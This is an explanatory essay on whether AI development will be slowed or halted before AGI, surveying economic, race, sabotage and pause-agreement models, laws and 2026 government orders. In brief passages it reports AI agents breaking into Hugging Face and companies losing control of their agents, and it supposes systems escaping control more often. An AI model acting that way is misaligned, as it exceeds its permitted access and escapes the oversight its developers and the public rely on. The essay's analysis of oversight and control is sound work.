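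In their simulation, γ is 1.5, technology improves by 2% a year and the risk today is 0.1% a year. The planner gives up nothing for safety for roughly another 25 years. Consumption growth eventually settles at 0.8% a year, because the planner puts the rest of each year's progress into safety. Civilisation has about a 65% chance of surviving indefinitely.

If AI raised technology growth to 20% a year, technology would take 2.5 years instead of 25 to reach the level at which the planner starts to act. The planner would start a little sooner than that, because a richer future is worth more protection. Restrictions therefore arrive at roughly the same level of technology however fast progress is, much as they do with the capability hazard in the ten-step example.

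These restrictions wouldn't delay AGI, though, because A grows at a fixed rate whatever the planner does, and x limits only the deployment of technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that faster progress is usually safer, because civilisation spends less time at each dangerous level. In their example, a ten-year leap forward raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. In a newer version (2025), they conclude that the risk-minimising growth rate is typically positive and may easily be high.

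The result is less clear if the danger comes from developing new technology rather than from having it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also consider a yearly risk that rises with the speed of progress. If doubling the speed exactly doubles the yearly risk, total risk stays the same without a policy response, because progress passes through each level of technology in half the time. With a policy response, the planner becomes stricter. Using the simulation's values for β and γ, and holding V fixed, doubling the speed at a given level of technology would lead the planner to cut consumption by a further 24%. Models rarely derive a reaction to speed from other assumptions, as this one does, instead of assuming it directly.

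According to the forum post *Summary: High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad objected to a 2020 version of the model because it tied risk to consumption, when technology seems a more likely source of the worst dangers. The newer version ties risk directly to technology, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner think it survives the criticism.

### How much risk is worth accepting

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, gives the planner a choice closer to a development brake, which is how long to keep running an AI that speeds up growth but might kill everyone. Each year of use raises consumption by g and carries a risk δ of extinction. The planner should continue as long as

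v(c) ≤ g / δ

where v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years' worth of consumption. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000, so v is about 6. If AI adds 10% to consumption each year, an American planner should stop at once if the yearly risk is above 10/6, or 1.7%.

Below that level, the planner runs the AI for a while and then stops, because v rises as people get richer and have more to lose. How soon it stops depends on γ, defined as before. The middle columns of the table assume 10% growth and a risk of 1% a year. The last three columns give the highest one-off risk of extinction worth accepting. They come from a second version of the model, in which the planner decides only once whether to adopt AI.

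| γ | Years of use | Total risk accepted | Cutoff: 10% growth | Cutoff: infinite consumption | Cutoff: 10% growth, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (1.01 for the cutoffs) | 40 | 33% | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 4% | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 2% | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With γ at 1, the planner accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction to make everyone 55 times richer. With γ at 2, even infinite consumption isn't worth a risk of more than about 7%, because people who already live well gain little from consuming more. The planner would accept a much larger risk for an AI that halved the death rate, since the benefit and the danger are then both measured in years of life.

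Jones describes the risks of 1% and 2% a year as "completely made up", and the results are very sensitive to them. At 2%, the planner never starts running AI for any γ in the table. A forecaster using this rule would need to know what officials believe about δ. A single frightening accident could change that belief by more than the difference between a risk at which the planner runs AI for 40 years and one at which the planner bans it immediately.

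Jones also points out that poorer people should be more willing to gamble. If γ is 2, a year of life for someone who consumes half as much as the average American is worth only 2.5 years of consumption, so that person should accept a risk of up to 4% a year. A poorer country's government could therefore want to stop later than a richer country's, even if both have the same evidence and the same opinion of the danger.

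### Waiting to learn whether AI is dangerous

A planner may also want to slow adoption of a new technology to learn whether it is dangerous. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy in which each industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology might have disastrous uses, and an industry that has switched may be unable to go back. The longer no disaster happens, the more confident people become that none will.

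Let O and N be the quality of the old and new technologies, growing at rates g_O and g_N. Let p be the current probability that the new technology is the disastrous kind, r the yearly chance that a disaster then strikes, and s the chance that an industry is stuck afterwards. Let D be the yearly damage in that industry as a multiple of what the new technology produces, and ρ the rate at which the planner discounts the future. In the version where both technologies suit each industry equally well, the industry should switch when

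N − O > p × r × s × [O/(ρ − g_O) + (D − 1) × N/(ρ − g_N)]

The left side is this year's gain from switching, and the right side is the expected loss from being stuck with a harmful technology. When g_N is close to ρ, the last denominator is very small and the loss is very large, because the damage grows almost as fast as the planner discounts it. The paper therefore finds that the planner should sometimes adopt a faster-improving technology more slowly.

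Their numerical example sets p at 20% initially, r at 5%, s at 50% and ρ at 4%, with D ranging from 1 to 5 across industries. The old technology improves by 2% a year. Under the rule, about 3% of industries should have adopted a technology that improves by 2.6% a year by year 20, and about 5% should have adopted one that improves by 3.8%. By year 40 the ranking is reversed, with shares of about 78% and 30%.

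If D is below 1, so that the technology is still worth having after a disaster, the result reverses and faster improvement justifies faster adoption. The model also requires g_N to be below ρ, so it doesn't cover the explosive growth that some people expect from AGI. It assumes that people learn about the danger just by waiting. If they could learn only by using the technology, it might be better to try it in a few industries early.

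Companies left to themselves would adopt the technology much faster than the planner would, because they bear only part of the damage. To illustrate this, Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a company's own loss is the square root of D. Companies in 97% of industries would then have adopted the faster technology after 40 years, while the planner would want 30%. The case for government action is therefore strongest when a technology is improving quickly and could do great harm. But this is another model in which only deployment slows, since the new technology keeps improving whether or not anyone adopts it.

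### What governments should do and what they will do

None of these results is a forecast. harsimony, in *modifying jones ai dilemma model*, calls the assumption that society can decide about AI collectively "a big if". Carl Shulman similarly objected that the 2020 version of the Kuznets curve model treats policy on existential risk as one decision by the whole world, based on how people trade consumption against danger (quoted by another reader in the forum thread *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*). A government that fears its rivals may accept risks that its citizens would give up consumption to avoid, however rich those citizens are.

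*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also gives poor coordination as a reason why risk might not fall as societies get richer. Another reason it gives is that AI systems' values could become fixed before people realise that growth is increasing the danger. The planner in these models always knows the risk, or at least learns about it at a steady rate.

There is some evidence that real societies move in the planner's direction. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes models in which societies increasingly favour safety over growth as consistent with data. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the world spent about $100 million on reducing existential risk in 2020, and work suggesting that people spent nothing on it 300 years ago because the idea barely existed. They think the true 2020 figure was much higher because it should include the cost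 of regulation. But a trend over three centuries is weak evidence of whether governments would react to AI within the two or three years that matter for a near-term forecast.

The planner also acts without delay. A lag that hardly matters in normal times could make the policy fail during an AI boom. In the Kuznets curve model, if a government responded two years late, technology improving by 2% a year would be 4% more advanced than the planner intended, while technology improving by 20% a year would be 49% more advanced. Without safety measures, the yearly risk in the simulation would be higher by the same percentages.

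### Racing to the precipice

Rivalry changes how much a team chooses to slow, because a cautious team may lose. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows this with a model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, here between 0 and 1, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and the winner's s is the chance that its AI doesn't cause a disaster. A team scores 1 if it wins safely, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e is enmity, or how much a team minds losing.

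Suppose two teams know that their capabilities are 0.7 and 0.5, and e is 0.5. If the leader chose perfect safety, the other team could win by setting its own safety just below 0.8. It would then score almost 0.8, compared with 0.5 for letting the leader win. To prevent this, the leader has to cut its safety until undercutting no longer pays, which happens when

s = lead / e = 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4

The chance of disaster is then 60%. If the lead were 0.05, the chance would be 90%. If e were 0.2, the leader could be perfectly safe and still win.

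If the leading country's government passed a law requiring a safety level of 0.8, the foreign team would win with a safety level just below 0.6, and the chance of disaster would fall from 60% to about 40%. But the leading country would consider itself worse off, because it values the safer foreign win at 0.3 and the riskier win at home at 0.4. The rivalry therefore leaves the government with no reason to pass the law, even though the law would make the world safer.

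More teams make the race more dangerous. With e at 1, two teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, both choose a safety level of 0.5. With three teams, the level falls to a third. Information can also increase the danger. If the two teams know both capabilities, the winner's safety level averages a third, as does the gap between the teams. Close races are especially dangerous because either team could lose by being cautious. The model therefore predicts that if competitors draw level as AGI approaches, they will slow down least at the time when caution is most needed.

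The result depends on a single prize going to whoever finishes first, and on teams being unable to make binding agreements. The model also treats safety only as a disadvantage. In practice, customers may avoid an unreliable AI, and a company that loses control of its agents may have to stop training, as OpenAI did twice in 2026.

### How far a leader can slow down alone

The race model doesn't include calendar time, so it can't show how many months a leading country could give up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models the period from the Automated Coder to TED-AI, which takes 18 months at full speed. A rival country starts six months behind and progresses through its own research and by picking up ideas from the leader. The second source shrinks to nothing as the gap closes. Gan takes the six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project and calculates that, with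 these values, 81% of the rival's initial progress must come from the leader.

On these numbers, the leader could halt for almost a year without being overtaken, or slow down for longer without stopping. At the same date and level of capability, the rival's research runs at only about 13% of the leader's full speed, so a leader who stayed slightly above that pace would still finish first, after 47 months instead of 18. Rivalry therefore limits a domestic slowdown to about 29 months of delay, much more than the two-month lead in *AI 2027* would allow. But a leader who delayed that long would have no time left by the end to respond to anything the rival did.

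A pause delays AI by less than its own length, because the supply of computing power keeps growing. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research capacity therefore doubles every year. A leader who paused for 36 months would reach TED-AI only 3.6 months after restarting, so the pause would delay TED-AI by less than 22 months. By the same equations, a 12-month pause would delay it by about five months. The delay would be longer if the pause also stopped chip purchases.

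Some domestic rules could make the world less safe. If the rival keeps racing, a rule that slows the leader whenever its monthly risk reaches a ceiling cuts the chance of catastrophe from the leader's own AI, considered alone, from 75% to 65%. But it raises the global chance from 80% to 97%, because the rule takes effect late, when models are most dangerous, and lets the rival catch up and build similarly dangerous systems. A 12-month pause at the start, with safety research continuing, lowers the global chance to 29%.

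These percentages assume that the danger ends when the first country reaches TED-AI. If both countries' programmes have to run to completion, the 12-month pause lowers the global risk only from 99% to 94%. Gan presents all these figures as a scenario, not as estimates. For a forecaster, the more useful result is that the timing of a domestic slowdown can matter as much as its length.

### Sabotage as a brake

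*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that countries will sabotage any project that seems likely to give another country dominance through AI. The methods range from covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run to missile strikes on data centres. The three call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and believe the major AI powers are already in it.

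They argue in prose, but a simple rule captures much of the idea. Let P be the chance that the leader's project will bring dominance if nobody interferes, L the rival's loss in that case, f the chance that sabotage would prevent it, and K the cost of an attack, including retaliation. The rival attacks if

P × f × L > K

If L is 100, K is 10 and sabotage always works, the rival attacks once P passes 10%. A leader who expects this will stop just short of 10%, so the threat can slow AI development without an attack, a treaty or trust between the two countries.

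However, the rival has to notice that P has risen. It might underestimate the leader's progress and never attack, or overestimate it and attack a project that was no threat. If the leader hid or dispersed its data centres so that sabotage worked only half the time, the threshold would rise from 10% to 20%. And if P jumped from 5% to 60% in a few weeks because AI had begun to automate research, the rival might not have time to prepare. Deterrence also depends on K, because a nuclear-armed leader could threaten retaliation so severe that the rival never attacked.

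The proposal's advice is to make the threat clearer and less likely to escalate, for example by agreeing on which responses come first and building data centres far from cities. The proposal is accurate as a prediction only if governments will risk a war over a forecast of what someone else's software will be able to do. They might prefer to speed up their own programmes, as governments do in most of the scenarios described earlier.

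### Agreements with a clock

Two countries could instead agree to pause, as they do in *AI 2040*. Gan models such an agreement as a game in which each government chooses whether to comply or secretly advance. The payoffs to each country, before the cost of monitoring, are:

| What happens | Payoff |
|---|---|
| It advances secretly and the other never responds | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
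| It waits while the other advances | 0.6 |

Both countries prefer a joint pause to a race, but each would do even better by cheating. They can deter cheating by paying for inspections that are likely to expose it in time. Suppose inspections detect a secret programme at a rate of m per month, and the other country has w months in which a response would still work. Complying is at least as good as cheating if

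m ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)] / w = 0.383 / w

Each country gains 1.5 from a joint pause, and monitoring reduces that gain by 27 per unit of m. Countries will therefore accept an m of at most 1.5/27, or about 0.056 detections per month. At that rate, the agreement can hold only if w is at least 0.383/0.056, or about 6.9 months.

The response window w shrinks even if both countries comply. Their models stay frozen, but their computing power keeps growing, so a secret programme that started later would catch up faster. In Gan's example, the leader has 12 months to respond if a breakout happens at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it happens a year later and 5.7 months if it happens after two years. The window falls below the 6.9-month limit after 18.9 months, even though neither the capability gap nor anyone's intentions have changed. If the agreement collapsed then, the leader would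 reach TED-AI about 27 months after the pause began, only nine months later than without an agreement.

Some changes would make the agreement last longer:

| Change to the example | Months for which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
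| The rival has equal compute, but is still six months behind | Cannot start |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Cannot start |

The exact dates mean little because, as Gan acknowledges, no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control in the payoffs. Gan also assumes that being overtaken at the frozen frontier is decisive. If reaching TED-AI first mattered instead, the rival's breakout would fail in the main example, because the leader would still get there first after its scheduled restart. The model does not predict that countries will cooperate when they can, because neither wants to pause alone and racing therefore remains a stable outcome throughout.

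An agreement that deters cheating may still not feel very safe. With the minimum monitoring needed for deterrence, a secret breakout has a 68% chance of going undetected until it is too late. At that level, a government that weighs the odds is indifferent between cheating and complying, but a nervous president might reasonably want a much better chance of detection before signing.

### When shared fear helps

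Fear of AI makes a joint pause more attractive, but whether it makes one possible depends on what governments fear. Gan's payoff formulas can illustrate this, with survival worth 1 and sole control of AI worth 4, split equally if both countries race or both pause. Racing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, pausing subtracts 0.2, and a joint pause still carries a 10% risk of catastrophe. The rows of the table differ in the risk when one country advances and when both do. A joint pause is worth 2.5 to each country in every row.

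| Risk if one advances | Risk if both advance | Payoff from an unanswered breakout | Payoff if both race | Payoff from waiting while the other advances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 3.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 20% | 80% | 3.2 | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| 50% | 60% | 1.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 80% | 85% | 0.2 | −0.35 | 0 |

Greater fear of a race can make the agreement harder to keep. If the risk of killing everyone is 20% when one country builds AI alone and 40% when both race, both are tempted to cheat, but each would restart its own programme if it caught the other, so monitoring can work. If the risk from a race is 80% instead, cheating is just as tempting, but a country that discovered it would rather wait than start a race that would probably kill everyone. The threat to restart is then not credible, so no amount of monitoring deters cheating.

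Gan finds the same problem when the game uses the high risks from the main scenario. An agreement can't hold for the first six months, because a race would be too dangerous for countries to believably threaten to restart it. Safety research then makes a race survivable enough for the threat to be believable, but the agreement lasts only until month 10.4. If the danger is much lower, the threat is believable from the start, but a joint pause is worth so little that the countries won't pay for the monitoring.

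A pause is easier to maintain when governments fear their own AI. If even a lone programme carries a 50% risk, neither country wants to cheat, though each would still race if it expected the other to. They then need only enough evidence to reassure each other, not inspections frequent enough to deter cheating. At 80%, each country would pause whatever the other did, so a treaty would hardly be necessary.

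AI progress could push governments towards these last two cases if more capable systems escaped control more often. An accident at a company's own laboratory would probably push them harder than a warning about foreign AI, which could just as easily be a reason to hurry. But progress also makes the prize larger. A lone breakout stops being attractive once its risk passes 34% if control is worth 4, or 47% if control is worth 12. In this example, a risk above 55% makes a breakout unattractive however large the prize becomes, because a joint pause also gives each country a 90% chance of surviving to claim half of it.

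## Do brakes become likelier as AGI approaches?

As AI gets closer to AGI, more people have a reason to want a brake, but governments may become less able to impose one. Whether brakes become more likely depends on which of these shifts happens faster. Whether they delay AGI also depends on how long before AGI they start.

### Where the chance of a brake peaks

Let c be the capability of the best AI, running from 0 to 1 at AGI. Suppose that pressure for a brake grows as c^m. Feasibility, the share of that pressure that governments can turn into a brake, falls as (1 − c)^n. The hazard per step of capability is then

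λ = K × c^m × (1 − c)^n

The constant K sets the overall level and doesn't affect where the hazard peaks. The peak comes where a small rise in c adds as much pressure, in percentage terms, as it removes feasibility. That happens when m/c = n/(1 − c), which gives

c = m/(m + n)

If m and n are both 1, the hazard peaks halfway to AGI, as it did in the earlier example of growing political resistance. If m is 3 and n is 1, pressure builds later and the hazard peaks three-quarters of the way there. The second half of the path then contains 81% of the expected brakes, but the last tenth contains only 8%.

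This shape is only an illustration. No data support particular values of m and n, and the formula forces the hazard to zero at AGI, which assumes that governments will have lost all ability to impose a brake by then. If they instead lose only a share b of that ability, feasibility is 1 − b × c, and the hazard rises all the way to AGI as long as b is at most m/(m + 1). This means governments must keep at least half of their ability if m is 1, and at least a quarter if m is 3.

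### Signs of rising pressure

Different measures of pressure suggest different values of m. American concern about AI rose until 2023 and then levelled off, which would fit an m below 1, but Congress became much more active only in 2026. In September, LaCasse described talks on a safety bill between senators Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and Ted Cruz and John Thune, both Republicans, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that two other senators, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, were pressing for a vote on their own bill.

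*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that three serious bills on the most advanced AI were under consideration by December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

It is hard to tell how much of this activity was caused by more capable AI, because it followed a major accident and took place around an election. OpenAI's support for four California bills is more directly linked to capabilities. In announcing it, Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, explained that the company had reconsidered some bills it had not previously endorsed after the recent jump in capabilities. But OpenAI also had other reasons to look cooperative two months after its agents broke into Hugging Face, so this is only modest evidence that more capable AI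 increases pressure for regulation.

### How governments could lose the means

The philosopher of technology David Collingridge described a general version of the problem in 1980. Society can easily change a new technology while its harms are still hard to foresee, but by the time the harms are obvious, change is slow and expensive. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) notes that Collingridge did not consider this dilemma insurmountable. Economic and political dependence is one reason change gets harder, and Barnett adds several technical reasons.

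Barnett starts from a plan in which governments restrain AI by banning training runs above a compute threshold, moving large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres and tracking every new chip. The plan would be easier to carry out now than later, because a few factories make nearly all advanced AI chips and most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres.

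Smuggling and ordinary sales are spreading chips to more countries. A hidden stock big enough for one large training run could defeat a ban, so the number of chips governments can't track matters more than the share they can. Governments that expect a ban may also stockpile chips in advance, so talk of a future ban could make it harder to enforce.

The compute needed to reach a given capability also falls each year, by a factor of 3 to 60 according to estimates Barnett cites. Suppose a dangerous model needs 1,000 times as much compute as an unmonitored cluster can provide. The cluster could train an equivalent model after 6.3 years at the slow rate, or after 20 months at the fast rate. Methods that split one training run across many small sites would shorten both times.

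Once somebody has trained a dangerous model, a ban on training no longer contains it. A company might need 100,000 chips to train a model but only a few to run it. The largest open models have weights (the numbers that make up the model) of about one terabyte, which fit on an ordinary hard drive. Training normally leaves many copies of the weights on different machines. A country that deleted all of them could not prove it to a rival, so governments would have to monitor every small cluster that could run the model.

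Automated research would weaken the plan further. Barnett expects that any restraint lasting more than a few months would need some limits on AI research, because better algorithms would otherwise make the compute threshold less effective. Few people today can advance the frontier, so governments could track them and interview them about their work. This monitoring would achieve much less if AI systems could do the research themselves on existing chips.

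Barnett rates algorithmic progress and the creation of a dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse, but a government's refusal to accept inspections as reversible. A new president could restore the political will for a brake, but couldn't undo the algorithmic progress that made training cheaper.

Governments can also improve their ability to act. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that the United States use its talks with China to prepare ways of verifying limits on AI. If such work went well, feasibility could rise for some years before it fell, a possibility not included in the formula above.

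### Points of no return

According to Barnett, governments may recognise a point of no return only after passing it. Nobody knows how widely chips can spread before tracking them becomes hopeless, or can tell before training a model what it will be able to do.

Suppose braking AI stays highly feasible until some unknown level of capability, then quickly becomes infeasible. Until that point, the chance of a brake would rise with pressure, and each year would bring more bills and stricter orders. The same would happen if the chance kept rising until AGI. Forecasters can't tell the two cases apart from growing pressure alone, so they also have to watch chips, training costs and inspections.

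Barnett advises acting early instead of waiting for a clearer signal. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) makes a similar case with an analogy to pandemics, in which closing borders works best before the disease has spread, when officials know least about it. But officials who act early will sometimes restrict things that turn out to be harmless. Barnett tries to limit this risk by recommending preparations, such as chip tracking and transparency rules, that don't themselves halt AI.

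### Time for a brake to work

The response lag is the time between the event that triggers a brake and when the brake starts to slow progress. Suppose the sixth step in the ten-step example triggers a rule that takes two years to come into force. In the fast world, the remaining four steps take two years, so the rule takes effect just as AGI arrives. In the slow world, they take eight years, so the rule is in force for six years before AGI would otherwise have arrived.

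The lag is more damaging when the hazard peaks late, because more triggers come when little time remains. The table compares three hazards per step of capability, each with the same two-year lag.

| Hazard proportional to | Peak | Expected brakes that start before AGI, fast world | Expected brakes that start before AGI, slow world |
|---|---|---|---|
| c × (1 − c) | 0.5 | 65% | 97% |
| c³ × (1 − c) | 0.75 | 34% | 92% |
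| c³ | At AGI | 13% | 66% |

If brakes keep becoming likelier until AGI arrives, most of those triggered in the fast world will take effect too late unless the lag is much shorter than two years.

The lag varies enormously with the kind of brake:

| Response | Counted from | Response lag | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order against two Anthropic models, June 2026 | Public launch of one of the models | 3 days | 18 days |
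| OpenAI's halt to some research runs, July 2026 | Hugging Face incident | "Immediately", by its own account | Varied by run |
| Federal limits on frontier AI | OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 | None passed after 136 days | None yet |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act on company accounts, 2002 | Bankruptcy of the energy company Enron | 8 months to pass | Still in force |
| Dodd-Frank Act on banks, 2010 | Collapse of the bank Lehman Brothers | 22 months to pass | Mostly still in force |

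The Anthropic order shows how fast a government can move. On 12 June 2026, three days after the company launched Claude Fable 5 to the public, the US government barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company responded by removing both models for every customer. Officials apparently believed that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. A note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, describes the order as the first known American use of export control powers of its kind.

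Two weeks later, the government let a small group of cyber defenders use Mythos 5 again (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). It lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

Companies can respond even faster if they decide in advance what will make them stop. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's safety policy already committed it to pause development if a model reached a "Critical" level of risk. Under rules that OpenAI described in August, its monitoring system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The company's *Managing frontier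 AI risk* says that by November a central system could stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. These times apply only to individual jobs, though, and only after a person or system has noticed the problem. An OpenAI team saw early signs of the Hugging Face incident in May.

Ordinary laws are much slower. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the House over the summer of 2026, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) partly attributes the lack of consensus to President Trump's opposition.

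### Could an emergency order reach training?

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, written soon after the employees' petition of July 2026, argues that the government could already slow American companies down with little setup. In its simplest proposal, companies would have to spend all their compute on serving customers, leaving none for training. Auditors with extensive access to each company could check how it used its compute.

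One reader of the AI Futures Project post objected that no existing law gives officials this power. The Supreme Court, the reader said, had refused to stretch an emergency economic law to cover peacetime tariffs, and Congress designed the Defense Production Act to make factories produce more, not less. A new law would need detailed rules, which often take an agency another 12 to 24 months to write. The reader estimated that the whole process would take four to six years. Another reader answered that Congress has passed emergency laws within days, and that the government was already blocking AI models without a specific law.

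The Anthropic order supports the second reader on speed. It doesn't show whether officials could stop a training run, because export controls restrict who may have access to a technology, and a company can train a model without giving any foreigner access to it. An order that a judge suspended within a week would achieve little, but one that courts struck down after a year could still cover most of the period that matters. If AI takes 18 months to get from the Automated Coder to TED-AI, as in Gan's model, and the first milestone triggers a law that takes as long to pass as Dodd-Frank did, the law would arrive four months after the second milestone.

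Rules that are already in force when AI accelerates avoid much of this lag. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that safeguards don't necessarily fail when AI changes faster than officials can respond, since existing rules may cover the change and companies can postpone deployment until a response is ready. The MONITOR Act, one of the three bills from December, would require the government's approval before a company releases an advanced model. Slow officials would then delay the release instead of responding too late, although the company could still use the model internally.

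Another of the AI Futures Project's proposals would get stronger as progress sped up, without legislators having to notice the acceleration or vote again. It would let companies do AI research only with models that had finished training at least nine months earlier. In the ten-step example, their research tools would be 1.5 steps behind the frontier in the fast world but less than 0.4 steps behind in the slow one.

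### Likelier, weaker or peaking earlier

The argument that brakes become likelier until AGI rests mainly on emergency powers. President Trump opposes slowing AI, yet his administration blocked two models within days of a launch. Later in June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the administration had approved, at the government's request. A framework for security reviews of up to 30 days before release was then voluntary and incomplete. By December, a White House body called the SI Force had given leading developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors. If each stronger model gives officials a better reason to intervene, and most training still takes place in a few large data centres, the chance of a brake could keep rising.

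An order that restricted training as well as release would be strong evidence for this view. So would AI chip inspections that were working before companies automated research, since they would show that slowing AI was becoming more feasible as the pressure to do so grew.

Brakes could instead weaken from now on, if cheaper training, the spread of chips and political dependence make them less feasible faster than pressure for them grows. The public might also learn of the strongest models too late to react. On this view, brakes have already peaked, and the many bills of 2026 won't lead to much. Evidence for it would include governments responding less to each new accident, or small unmonitored clusters training models that recently needed a large data centre. An 18-day order and a summer of stalled bills are consistent with this view, but also with pressure not having grown enough yet.

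The hazard could also rise for a few more years and then fall before AGI. Lehane says roughly this when he describes a "closing window" for safeguards before AI outpaces the institutions that govern it. OpenAI has seen models that outsiders haven't, so the warning deserves some attention, but the company also wants Congress to pass its preferred kind of law. The clearest sign of such a peak would be officials wanting stricter limits than before but abandoning them because they can't enforce them.

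A fall in political activity wouldn't be enough to answer this question, because elections also affect when legislators can act. *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, September 2026) reported that Congress had almost run out of time to act before the midterms. A new Congress can take up the issue again in January 2027, whatever has happened to AI by then.

An early peak in hazard seems most plausible for new laws and treaties, which need time and technical means of enforcement. Emergency orders depend less on either, so their hazard could rise until AGI or close to it. A model with a single hazard for all brakes would leave out this difference. An emergency order near AGI also may not slow progress as much as a law passed several years earlier.

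### Likely brakes and long delays

Some kind of brake can be almost certain even if the delay to AGI is small. The June order, for example, removed two models from customers for 18 days, but Anthropic could keep training new ones, apart from any disruption from barring its foreign employees from using the two models. The order might even have freed some compute for research. The AI Futures Project's proposals would instead restrict the development of new models rather than customers' access to existing ones. One of them reserves 70% of a company's compute for customers and 25% for published safety research, which leaves 5% for improving models. For the company in the earlier example, which spent 60% of its compute on research, that would be a twelvefold cut.

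The timing of a brake also affects the delay. Permanently halving the speed of progress, which delayed AGI by five years in an earlier example, would delay it by only six months if AGI were six months away. A brake that late would have to be ten times as likely to give the same expected delay. A complete halt of fixed length, however, delays AGI by the same amount whenever it begins, as long as progress resumes at its old pace.

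According to the AI Futures Project, domestic limits could delay AGI by about a year at most because China is close behind, while an international agreement could delay it by years and perhaps decades. A 10% chance of an agreement that delays AGI by ten years adds as much to the expected delay as a domestic halt that is certain to delay it by one year.

A certain one-year domestic halt and a 10% chance of an agreement that causes a ten-year delay have the same expected delay, but they would change a forecast very differently. The halt makes every date a year later, while the possible agreement barely moves the median but shifts 10% of the probability a decade later. A forecaster who reports only the chance of a brake would give the halt 100% and the agreement 10%, and readers couldn't tell from those figures that the expected delays are equal.
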